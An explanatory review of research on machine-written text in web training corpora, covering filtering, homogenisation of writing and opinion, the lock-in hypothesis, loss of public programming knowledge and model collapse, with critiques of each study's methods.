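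$$p' = \frac{rp}{rp + 1 - p}$$

If $p$ is 24%, a filter that keeps machine-written pages twice as often as human-written ones would raise the machine-written share to 39%, and one that keeps them half as often would lower it to 14%.

Nobody has published a good estimate of $r$ for a major corpus, but simple filtering rules do not seem to remove most machine-written text. Before looking for machine-written sites, He and Govindan applied the rules used for Dolma, an open training corpus. These rules remove repetitive pages, as well as lines without closing punctuation, but chatbots seldom produce either. The 20.9% figure is for sites that had at least 15 pages left after this filtering.

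Learned filters may favour machine-written text. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) points out that their quality scores predict how useful a page will be for training, not whether it is accurate or original. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the DCLM project trained its widely used filter on examples of good text that included machine-written instructions and answers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that learned classifiers fail to separate generated from genuine text and score some generated text higher than genuine text.

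Machine-written text reaches filtered corpora. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that four markers of such text became more common in recent years in two large filtered corpora, FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC.

Filters also can't restore what the crawler never collected. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, 2026) makes this point about all corpora built on Common Crawl. If carefully edited human sites block crawlers more often than small commercial sites do, the crawl will contain a larger share of machine-written text than the web does.

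Older snapshots, however, lower the machine-written share of a training corpus. Based on the growth rates, about 11% of pages were machine-written in January 2025. Olmo 3's web text comes from more than a decade of snapshots ending in 2024, so its share before filtering would have been well below 11%. A corpus made only from the latest snapshots would be about 24% machine-written before filtering.

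### Six common beliefs about machine-written text

Dolezal's team also tested six beliefs about what machine-written text does to the web. They calculated the share of their sample that was machine-written each month and correlated it with a measure of the text. The correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall in perfect step and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

| Belief | What the team measured | Correlation | p-value |
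|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas become less varied | Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| False statements become more common | Share of checked claims that were false | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Writing becomes more cheerful | Share of pages with positive sentiment | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Pages link less to other sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| Text becomes longer and emptier | How far the text can be compressed | −0.02 | 0.89 |
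| Individual styles disappear | Three-letter sequences that pages share | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Only the results for similarity and positive sentiment are statistically significant. The team also compared machine-written pages directly with human-written ones. The average similarity was 0.070 between two machine-written pages and 0.053 between two human-written ones. The average positive sentiment score was 0.70 for machine-written pages and 0.34 for human-written ones.

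Machine-written pages are a third more similar to each other than human-written pages are, but both similarity scores are close to zero, so two machine-written pages picked at random usually have little in common. The difference would also have little effect on the web as a whole so far. If 35% of pages are machine-written, both pages are machine-written in only 12% of random pairs. Assuming that mixed pairs are no more alike than human ones, the average similarity would rise by about 4%.

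The four other results do not rule out an effect from machine-written text. With 33 months of data, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link with uniform style. In the team's survey, 83% of respondents agreed that individual styles were disappearing, and the correlation of 0.24 is not enough to confirm or refute that. Counting shared three-letter sequences is also a crude measure of style, since pages on the same topic share many words.

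The result for false statements is weaker still. Fifty people each checked claims from five articles, and some articles went to more than one person, so each monthly error rate rests on fewer than eight articles. The team counted a claim as false only if the checkers found evidence against it. If a model invented a detail about a small firm that nobody else had written about, the checkers would probably have marked it as lacking evidence rather than false.

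### Why two rising lines prove little

The machine-written share of the web rose almost continuously between 2022 and 2025, so it will correlate with anything else that rose steadily in those years, whether or not the two are connected. If the share and electric car sales had both risen in a straight line, for example, their correlation would be exactly 1.

If more small businesses went online in those years, for example, the web would have become more cheerful even without chatbots. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* found shifts in filtered web corpora that began well before 2022, so machine-written text can't fully explain them.

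The p-values are also too low, because they were calculated as if 33 neighbouring months were independent. A stronger test would remove the trend from both series and check whether similarity jumped in the months when the machine-written share rose unusually fast. The team could also have run a placebo test on data from before ChatGPT, using the date in place of the machine-written share.

Comparing pages directly avoids the problem of shared trends, but the differences it finds may reflect the type of site rather than who or what wrote it. He and Govindan found a clear financial motive, such as selling a service or showing advertisements, on 80% of mostly machine-written sites in Common Crawl and 60% of the others. Personal and organisational sites were rarely machine-written. A plumber's home page, for example, is cheerful and resembles other plumbers' home pages, whoever writes it. The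 sentiment score also used only the first 500 characters of each page, which on a business site are often a sales pitch.

The detector may also exaggerate the similarity. It flags pages with patterns typical of chatbots, so the flagged pages share some features because of how they were selected, and it is more likely to miss the most unusual machine-written pages. Length could also contribute, as it did in Liu and Shu's study of Stack Exchange, because longer pages are more often machine-written. The team used a model designed to compare sentences, which may reduce this problem, but they did not match the pages by length.

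Comparing pages from the same site would remove much of the difference between businesses and hobbyists. He and Govindan found 4,774 sites, about 14% of those they could check, whose later pages look clearly more machine-written than their pages from before ChatGPT. Only about 334 would have looked that way by chance. If these sites' pages became more cheerful and more alike when their owners switched to a model, while similar sites that didn't switch stayed the same, the model would be a much more likely cause.

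## Do chatbots narrow the opinions people express?

In experiments, people who write with a chatbot's help usually produce more similar texts, and a slanted chatbot can shift the opinions they express. Nobody has yet shown that chatbots have narrowed the range of opinions in public writing. The most ambitious attempt to find such an effect in real use had mixed results, and it measured which subjects people raised rather than which side they took.

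### Old evidence that returns as new

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that interactions between chatbots and their users can lead people to settle on a false belief. A model learns what people believe from their writing and feedback, then repeats those beliefs to other users. Those users treat the model's answer as an independent opinion and become more confident in the belief. Developers train the next model on what these more confident users write, and the cycle continues. In lock-in, one belief dominates, the alternatives fade, and new evidence hardly changes anyone's mind.

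The team's mathematical version has one model and $N-1$ users, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. In each round, everyone takes one noisy measurement of their own. Their confidence is the number of measurements they think their estimate rests on. The model also adds in each user's confidence, multiplied by a trust factor $a$, and each user adds in the model's confidence, multiplied by $b$. If $M_t$ is the model's confidence after round $t$ and $U_t$ is each user's, then

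$$M_{t+1} = (t+1) + (N-1)\,a\,U_t \qquad U_{t+1} = (t+1) + b\,M_t$$

Putting the second equation into the first gives the model's confidence two rounds later:

$$M_{t+2} = (t+2) + (N-1)\,a\,(t+1) + (N-1)\,ab\,M_t$$

The first two terms come from real measurements and grow steadily. The last term is the model's own earlier confidence, passed to the users and returned multiplied by $(N-1)ab$. Nobody recognises it as old, so everyone counts it again as new evidence, like someone who passes a rumour to a newspaper and then takes the printed story as confirmation.

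If $(N-1)ab$ is below 1, the echo fades and beliefs still approach the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially and soon outweighs all new measurements. Beliefs then settle near whatever the earliest measurements suggested, which is almost certainly at least slightly wrong.

With 101 participants (one model and 100 users) and $a = b = 0.1$, the factor is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is the threshold. At this point, beliefs still converge on the truth, but people become overconfident. If both trust factors rise to 0.11, the factor becomes 1.21. After 100 rounds, one early unit of confidence has grown to nearly 14,000, while each user has taken only 100 measurements.

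### How much depends on the assumptions

The threshold looks easy to reach mainly because trust in each person stays the same regardless of group size. If the model instead takes a simple average of its users, so that $a = 1/(N-1)$, the factor is just $b$, and lock-in requires users to trust the model more than themselves, however many users there are. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people give less weight to each member of a larger group.

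The result also requires that nobody discounts repeated evidence. A user who realised that the model had learned from people like them could give its answer less weight, but people may not do this reliably. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the two answers differed, participants switched to the AI's answer 33% of the time.

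Users in this version also never talk to each other. Conversation could protect them if they brought independent evidence or noticed that they had all heard a claim from the same chatbot. But if they trusted each other as they trust the model, conversation would make lock-in easier, because old beliefs could return in more ways.

Even above the threshold, the false belief could be close to the truth. The users' measurement errors are independent, so with 100 users the early errors mostly cancel out, and the group might settle on a value off by only about a tenth of one person's typical error. A badly wrong belief would be more likely if most people started with the same mistake, but the model does not include that case. Real language models can also learn from sources other than human opinion, which Qiu's team lists among the forces against lock-in.

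Personalised chatbots might preserve more variety between people. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulated 100 authors who shared a writing model. Diversity fell at first and then levelled off. The final diversity score was 0.171 when the model adapted to each author and 0.057 when it adapted to the whole group. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Both could be right, since people can stay different from each other while each becomes more fixed in their own view.

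The team also simulated lock-in with 100 agents played by a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents started with opinions taken from Reddit on four subjects, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had access to the group's opinions. On all four subjects, the agents converged near one extreme or the other. Much of this convergence was built into the instructions, though. The team told the agents that the authority was an expert and instructed them to take an unambiguous stance. It also told the authority to choose from the existing opinions, and no new evidence entered the discussion.

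### A year of messages to ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that gave people access to OpenAI's models. It holds 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that seemed to come from automated programs because each began with the same 75 characters as more than 75 others.

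A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, about 5.4 million in all, and the team arranged them in a tree with broad clusters at the top and specific concepts at the bottom. The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. To measure their variety, the team picked pairs of concepts at random and found the smallest cluster that contained both. If the tree $T$ has $|T|$ concepts and that cluster has $|T_{uv}|$, the "lineage diversity" is

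$$D = 1 - \frac{\log\,(\text{average of } |T|/|T_{uv}|)}{\log |T|}$$

$D$ is 1 if every pair of concepts is unrelated, because the smallest cluster containing both is then the whole tree. It is 0 if all the concepts are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, $D$ would be 0.5 if the smallest cluster containing each pair had a thousand concepts.

The team first asked whether diversity fell over the year. It then used a regression kink design, which fits one curve to the data before the website switched to a new version of a model and another to the data after, and tests whether the slope changes at the switch. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend suggests that the switch caused it. Finally, the team checked whether each person's diversity fell as more new versions arrived, looking only at the most active 1% of users.

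| Test | Main measure | Five other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trend over the year, GPT-4 | Fell (p < 0.05) | Mostly fell |
| Trend over the year, GPT-3.5 | Rose (p < 0.05) | Mixed |
| Switch to GPT-4, January 2024 version | Turned down (p < 0.05) | Broadly agree |
| Switch to GPT-3.5, June 2023 version | Turned down (p < 0.05) | All agree (p < 0.05) |
| Switch to GPT-3.5, January 2024 version | Turned down (p < 0.05) | Only one agrees clearly |
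| Within heavy users, per new version | Fell (p = 0.07) | All fell, two with p < 0.05 |

The downturns at the three switches are the best evidence for the hypothesis. But diversity rose over the year in GPT-3.5 conversations about moral, political and religious subjects. The team suggests that users may have found more varied uses for chatbots over time. Across all subjects, diversity fell for both models. Diversity rose with use among light users of the site and fell with use among heavy users.

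### Why diversity might fall without lock-in

The measure compares the concepts people raise, not their opinions about them. If one person asks ChatGPT for arguments for abortion and another asks for arguments against it, they count as identical because they raise the same concept. Conversations could therefore cover fewer subjects without people disagreeing any less about them.

A few people repeating one subject can also lower $D$ sharply. In a tree of a million concepts, suppose that 99 of every 100 pairs have nothing in common and the other pair is the same concept twice. The average in the formula rises to about 10,000, and $D$ drops from 1 to 0.33. Removing messages with identical openings helps, but it would miss messages from a class of students who each phrased the same essay question differently.

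The trends for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could be opposite because users moved some kinds of task from one model to the other. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but doubt that it explains the large difference for value-laden subjects. A new version may also attract different tasks because it is better at them or refuses fewer requests.

The analysis of heavy users partly addresses this problem by comparing each person with themselves and adjusting for language, conversation length and the passage of time, but it cannot hold their tasks constant. For example, a student who asked about many subjects in autumn may spend spring on one dissertation. The results are also weak, since only two of the six measures gave a p-value below 0.05 (0.035 and 0.030), and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for running six tests.

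News events can produce a similar pattern. Liu and Shu studied 30 American political events and found that comments on two Reddit political forums became more alike in the week of an event and the week after. The effect disappeared by the sixth week. Someone analysing those months could mistake a shared topic for a shared opinion. Liu and Shu also tested a related before-and-after method on simulated data in which nothing had changed, and it gave a "significant" result in 10% to 15% of runs instead of the expected 5%. If Qiu's tests are similarly prone to false positives, their p-values are too low.

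The proposed loop also takes time. GPT-3.5's training data predates ChatGPT, so users could have influenced its later versions only through post-training. A new version might change what people discuss just by behaving differently, even if it learned nothing from its users. Qiu's team calls the evidence early-stage and says it does not know why the drops occurred. It suggests randomised experiments, which AI companies are best placed to run.

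### More alike, but not more moderate

Experiments give clearer evidence about writing. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults to write paragraphs about three political proposals each. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on that person's rating of the proposal, notes or own paragraph. The participants could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

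The AI-assisted paragraphs varied less on 22 of the 29 qualities that readers judged. For example, the standard deviation of the writers' apparent confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5 on a 100-point scale. The models reduced the variation mainly by raising the lowest scores. Writers who had seemed unconfident gained about 18 points, while those who had already seemed confident gained fewer than three.

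But the writers' opinions also seemed 4.5 points more extreme, so people can sound more alike without sounding more moderate. A corpus of such paragraphs would make the public seem more certain of its opinions than it is, and each paragraph would still appear under the person's own name.

The writers did little to prevent this. They edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. Warning them about the distortions made no clear difference. Röttger's team could halve the increase in extremity by generating several paragraphs and choosing the one closest to the writer's stance, but people then liked the AI version less. In real life, people may edit more carefully when something depends on the result.

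Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, seem to find the opposite effect. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use a chatbot. Among the 27 who used it heavily, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than in the group without a chatbot. Light users' essays resembled those written without a chatbot.

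Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the 68.9% is not a randomised result. People with no strong view may have been more willing to let it write the essay. If light users were as likely as the control group to take no side, merely offering people a chatbot raised the share of neutral essays by about a third. With only 100 participants, an effect of that size could easily be due to chance.

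The same team avoided this self-selection in a second test, using essays about self-driving cars that 86 students wrote in 2021. Three models revised the drafts using the same expert feedback the students received. The students' own revisions changed the essays in many directions, but the models' moved them in a common direction, often towards support for self-driving cars. Some essays' conclusions changed even when the team asked the models only to correct grammar.

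The two studies may differ because Röttger's participants had already taken a position, so the model could support it, often more forcefully than they had. Someone who asks for an essay on an open question without stating a position may get a balanced answer.

### When the chatbot takes a side

A chatbot can also change opinions directly. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

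*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* describes two later experiments, with 2,582 participants, that tested automatic suggestions on several social issues. It reports that biased suggestions shifted people's attitudes. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Science News' report on the work's publication in March 2026.

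The researchers deliberately biased these assistants, so the experiments show that a biased assistant can shift opinions but don't measure how biased ordinary chatbots are. Whether opinions narrow also depends on who uses which assistant. People's views would converge if everyone used an assistant that praised social media, but could move further apart if supporters and critics each used one that agreed with them.

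### Christmas, pizza and Diwali

A model's defaults can narrow people's writing even when nobody has given the model a political slant. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote short texts about a favourite food, a festival and a public figure, as well as a request for leave. Some of them saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, and the most common suggestions included pizza, sushi and Christmas.

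The average similarity between an Indian and an American text was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. To find out whose writing had changed, the researchers compared people who had used suggestions with people from the other country who had not. Indians moved towards Americans' ordinary style by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans moved towards Indians' by 0.12.

The researchers also trained a classifier to guess a writer's country. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 83.5% when writers had suggestions. For the requests for leave, which contain few obvious cultural references, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time.

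Some of the loss was in content. People who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Those who had suggestions wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings, details that would fit many festivals.

The general convergence is more certain than its direction. The researchers calculated the p-values as if thousands of pairs of texts were independent, although only 118 people wrote them. They also do not report a test of whether 0.22 is significantly larger than 0.12. The suggestions appeared whenever someone paused for a tenth of a second and supplied about half the text, so someone who consults a chatbot only occasionally would probably change less.

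### Petitions before and after an AI button

Outside the laboratory, the petition website Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. It fully launched the tool in the United States, Britain and Canada 11 weeks before Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used Australia as the control in a difference-in-differences analysis. They estimate that the tool wrote over half of the petitions where it was available.

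The average similarity between petitions rose by 0.056, or 23%, and their median length rose by 49%. "Stop" and "let" had been among the most common verbs in titles, but "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent. The petitions were no more likely to attract signatures or comments.

This is a better comparison than most studies of ChatGPT's release can make, because Australians had the same general chatbots and lacked only this tool. But the length of the petitions also changed, and Liu and Shu list this study among those in which longer texts could make similarity appear to rise. Comparing petitions of equal length would show how much of the 23% remains. The tool also used the same hidden instructions for everyone, which probably makes texts more alike than general chatbots do.

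Length does not seem to explain the whole effect in the story experiment that Liu and Shu reanalysed. The stories written with AI ideas were 10% to 17% longer. After an adjustment for length, those by writers who saw one idea were still about 0.21 standard deviations more alike, although the p-value was 0.06. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Moon and colleagues, 2026) also describes a controlled experiment by Padmakumar and He in which essays written with InstructGPT, an early model tuned on human feedback, were more alike in both vocabulary and content.

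### Where variety survived or grew

More similar wording does not always mean more similar ideas. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied code submitted from 2019 to mid-2026 to Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Submissions to the same contest became more alike in their literal code, but Burtch found no evidence that contestants' approaches converged. More submissions also used 42 as the starting value for random numbers, a programmers' joke from a comic novel that language models probably reinforced.

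Liu and Shu studied 6.06 million comments on two Reddit political forums and, after adjusting for comment length, found no convergence following ChatGPT's release. Conservative and liberal users on each forum had become much more alike between 2019 and 2022. Afterwards, the gap between them stayed level on one forum and widened slightly on the other. These comments are closer to ordinary political argument than the essays in the experiments, but the study covers only two forums and doesn't identify who used a chatbot.

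AI can increase the variety of people's ideas. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) asked more than 800 people from over 40 countries to think of unusual uses for objects such as a tyre. Participants first saw ideas from earlier participants, ChatGPT or both, and their own ideas became examples for later participants. Groups that saw many AI ideas produced more varied ideas, and the variety grew faster, but individual ideas were no more creative.

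The participants only read the AI's ideas and then wrote their own, whereas Röttger's participants could accept a finished paragraph. ChatGPT's examples also came from outside the group. Participants who did not see these examples saw only one another's ideas, which may have kept them closer to what others had already suggested. The researchers did not retrain ChatGPT on the participants' answers, so the experiment did not include the feedback loop that Qiu's team describes. A closer test would retrain the model on each group's ideas before showing its suggestions to the next group.

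## What might future models know less about?

Future models are most likely to know less about facts that only a few documents mention, and about software, errors and working practices that appeared after people stopped discussing such things in public. A general collapse in their abilities is unlikely if developers keep enough human-written text in the training data.

A programmer who solves a new problem with a chatbot usually publishes nothing, so later models have no account of the solution to learn from. People also publish text that a model wrote, and later models can pick up its omissions and mistakes. Developers can filter out some of this text, but filtering doesn't supply the missing solutions.

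### Why old posts cannot cover new problems

Stack Overflow's old answers are still useful for subjects that hardly change, such as how to sort a list, but they can't cover an error that first appeared in a program released in 2026.

Old posts can also give wrong advice about new software. Suppose the developers of a library (a collection of ready-made code) rename a function in 2026, and 2,000 existing threads use the old name. Ten years ago, a change like this might have prompted 200 threads that used the new name. If it now prompts two, the old name outnumbers the new one in the training data by 1,000 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. Model developers can give recent pages more weight only if people have written those pages.

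Working practices go out of date too. Programmers may stop recommending a library because it has a security flaw or its only maintainer has left. Old answers still recommend it, with no sign that the advice is now bad.

People kept discussing some new subjects. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimate that Stack Overflow posts about CUDA, a tool for running AI and other heavy computations on graphics cards, rose slightly after ChatGPT's release, though not by a statistically significant amount. They saw the smaller declines in less common programming languages as a limited reason for optimism. But their data end in 2023, well before new questions on the site almost stopped.

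Models tend to do worse on anything recent, because people had written less about it when the models' developers collected the training text. Testing a model on a new software library would therefore not be enough to measure what it has lost from people discussing libraries less in public. A better test would compare libraries of the same age, with similar documentation, that people discuss in public to different degrees. The libraries that people discuss more might still have more example code online, which would also help the model.

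### What could replace forum posts

Developers have other sources of knowledge about new software, but each leaves something out, and several are open only to certain companies.

| Source | Who can use it | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Anyone, unless the site blocks crawlers | Problems its writers did not foresee |
| Public code and bug reports | Anyone, within the licence terms | Solutions people tried and rejected |
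| Private chatbot conversations | The company that runs the chatbot | Answers from human experts |
| Licensed archives | Companies that reach an agreement | Anything people no longer post |
| Paid experts | Companies that can afford them | Problems nobody thinks to ask about |
| Tasks with checkable answers | Anyone with the software and enough computing power | Knowledge that no automatic test can check |

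Documentation and code are the closest public substitutes for Stack Overflow. Documentation explains how a program should behave, but people often went to Stack Overflow because the program behaved differently on their own computer. Bug reports on GitHub cover some of these cases, and the evidence from Italy's ban gave no sign that ChatGPT had displaced those reports. However, they mostly describe faults in the software, and many Stack Overflow questions came from people who had misunderstood software that worked.

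Private conversations may be the richest source of new problems for models to learn from. A coding agent's log can contain the error, the attempted fixes and the result of rerunning the program. Whether a company may train on these logs depends on its terms and its users' settings. Del Rio-Chanona's team warns that if companies do have permission, an early lead like OpenAI's could reinforce itself. University researchers and open projects such as Olmo 3 have no such logs of their own. They can use public collections such as WildChat, but these are small and soon go out of date.

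A licence gives a company access to text that already exists. In May 2024, OpenAI and Stack Overflow announced an agreement giving OpenAI access to the site's content through a commercial data service. This may have made the archive easier to use, but it gave programmers no new reason to post, and the number of questions kept falling. Licensing payments to a site could even discourage its contributors. Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026) argue in *From Competition to Collaboration* that volunteers may leave a forum if they feel that others are making money from their unpaid work.

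Developers can also pay experts to write questions and answers. This works for subjects where a company knows its model is weak. But forums collected problems that nobody had thought to look for, because anyone who ran into one could post it. The experts' work usually belongs to the company that paid them, so it doesn't replace the public record.

Training on checkable tasks needs no human answers. The developer gives a model a programming task with automatic tests, has it write many solutions, and adjusts it so that solutions like the successful ones become more likely. A model could learn to use a new library this way before anyone had written about it. But the tests check only what the code does, so they can't show whether experienced programmers would advise against the library, or why.

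### A trade in questions

Fono and colleagues propose another arrangement, in which a chatbot company sends a forum the questions its model can't handle. The company would get expert answers and the forum would get more activity, but neither would pay the other.

They simulated this with real questions posted on five Stack Exchange sites, including Stack Overflow, between July 2024 and July 2025. Each week, the company could submit up to 100 questions, and the forum could publish up to 50 of them. The team measured a question's value to the forum by how many people had viewed it, and its value to the model by perplexity:

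$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$th token before seeing it, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The team assumed that a model would learn more from questions with higher perplexity.

Perplexity and views were almost unrelated across the sites and three small open models. Their average correlation was −0.064, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means exactly opposite rankings. So the questions most useful to a model, by this measure, were usually not the ones that most interested the community.

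So submitting only the questions it wants most is a poor strategy for the company. With a model called Pythia, submitting the 100 questions with the highest perplexity gave the company 50% and the forum 31% of the value each could have had if both had shared all their information. When the company also predicted which questions the forum would accept, the company got 63% and the forum 70%. Across the three models, this second strategy gave the company 51% to 63% and the forum 58% to 70%.

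These percentages depend on perplexity being a good measure of what a model can learn, which is doubtful. The team calculated it from the first 64 tokens of each question and ignored the answers. A question full of odd variable names can have high perplexity even if the model could answer it easily, and a plainly worded question can have low perplexity even if no model could answer it. The team also didn't train any model on the answers.

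The simulation also did not test whether people would want to answer questions from an AI company. Its questions came from people who needed help, and other users had already viewed them. Volunteers who answer partly for recognition or to help a particular person might care less about improving a company's model.

### How repeated copying loses variety

Training on machine-written text can cause model collapse, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) divide into two stages in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In early collapse, the model loses rare content. By late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

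A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose human data follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with variance $\sigma^2$. A researcher draws 100 values from the curve, fits a new curve to them, draws 100 values from the new curve, and repeats the process. Only the first fit uses the human data.

Maximum likelihood, a standard way to fit a curve, picks the one that makes the observed values most probable. For $n$ values $x_i$ with average $\bar{x}$, it estimates the variance as

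$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2 \qquad\text{so that}\qquad E[\hat{\sigma}^2] = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\sigma^2$$

The variance estimate is slightly too small on average, because the values lie closer to their own average than to the true centre of the curve. With 100 values, the expected variance shrinks by 1% per generation. After 100 generations, it is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the original.

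Statisticians usually correct this bias by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$. This keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues, who use the corrected estimate, prove that the variance itself still collapses to zero with probability 1.

Both statements can be true because the random changes multiply. If the variance rises by 10% and then falls by 10%, 99% of it remains. The variance therefore shrinks in most sequences of generations, while a few sequences with a very large variance keep the average up. After 100 generations, a typical sequence keeps about 36% of its variance with the correction and about 13% without it, even though the average without it is 37%.

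Larger samples slow the loss of variance. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the number of generations before the variance nearly disappears grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples per generation. With a million samples per generation instead of 100, it would take about 10,000 times as many generations.

They also studied a case closer to language, in which a model learns only how often each word appears. Once a word is missing from one generation's sample, it cannot reappear in later generations. If the word appears $\lambda$ times in the original corpus, the probability that it survives $k$ generations is at least $1 - e^{-\lambda/k}$. This gives the following minimum chances of survival.

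| Appearances in the original corpus | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 63% | 10% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

The same reasoning suggests that a fix described in one forum thread is much more likely to be lost than the basic rules of a programming language, which appear in millions of documents. But this calculation assumes that a model simply copies the frequencies in its training text, and that each generation discards all the earlier text. A real language model can sometimes work out a rare fact from related ones, and it may fail to learn something that appears only once even when all its training text is human.

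### Replacing human text or adding to it

Shumailov's team made almost the same assumption in an experiment with a small language model, OPT-125m. They trained the existing model further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, and trained the next generation on that replacement. Later generations became worse at predicting the real articles and produced some sentences that the first model would almost never have written. When the team kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance declined only slightly.

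The team probably made the loss of variety worse by using beam search to generate text. Beam search compares several possible continuations and keeps the most probable, so it tends to leave out unusual wording even when the model could produce it.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it matters if model-written text replaces earlier training data or is added to it. The researchers trained small language models on short children's stories, had each model write the same number of new stories, and then trained the next model from scratch. When the new stories replaced the old ones, errors grew with each generation of models. When the researchers kept all the earlier stories as well, errors stayed level or fell.

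Adding data also makes the dataset larger, which could explain the improvement, so the team tried replacing the old stories with a larger number of generated ones. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so size alone didn't prevent the decline.

A simple mathematical model gives the same pattern. In it, each generation fits a straight-line relationship to data from earlier generations. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first generation's.

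| Generations | New data replace old | Larger sets of new data replace old | New data add to old (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

When researchers replace the data each generation, every generation adds the same amount of error. If they instead keep all the data, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the training data, so its mistakes count for a tenth as much. Because the measure is squared error, that batch adds only a hundredth of the first model's error. However many generations follow, the total is at most $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, or about 1.64 times the first model's error.

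We can learn little about rare knowledge from these results, because stories at a kindergarten reading level contain hardly any. Even the "original" stories were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The same team also trained image generators on photographs of faces. When they kept the old pictures, the generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. So a model can lose less common features even when its average error grows slowly.

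### Which case is closer to practice?

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider the experiments that keep old data to be more realistic, because developers do not delete the old web before they train a new model. They expect that models' average performance will not collapse but some rare content will disappear, though they say it is unclear how much or how quickly. Schaeffer also worked on the study by Gerstgrasser's team, so this is not an independent assessment of it.

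Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer's team found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen at all. Gerstgrasser's team cited the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

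Even when the training data still includes old data, whether models collapse depends on how they learn. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, a sequence of models can avoid collapse even as the human share of the accumulated data shrinks towards zero. But it also constructs artificial cases where those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily quickly.

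Keeping old text protects only the knowledge it contains, and no text from before ChatGPT covers a software library released in 2026. The first tutorials may be partly machine-written, and if few people discuss the library in public, there may be little human text to correct their mistakes. Models may therefore be most vulnerable to errors in machine-written text on the kinds of new subjects that people no longer write about.

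### Omissions and mistakes

The harm also depends on whether machine-written text merely leaves things out or gets them wrong. This distinction explains the seemingly conflicting conclusions of two papers by largely the same researchers.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, study omissions. They assume that a few items are very common and most are rare, as with words in a language, so that the $i$th most common item has a frequency proportional to $i^{-\beta}$. Generated text contains only the $k$ most common items. If a new model learns from $T$ samples of this text, its error is roughly

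$$\text{error} \approx T^{-(\beta-1)/\beta} + k^{-(\beta-1)}$$

More text reduces the first term but not the second. For example, with $\beta = 1.5$ and $k = 10{,}000$, the two terms are equal at a million samples. Beyond that, more generated text hardly helps, because it repeats the same 10,000 items.

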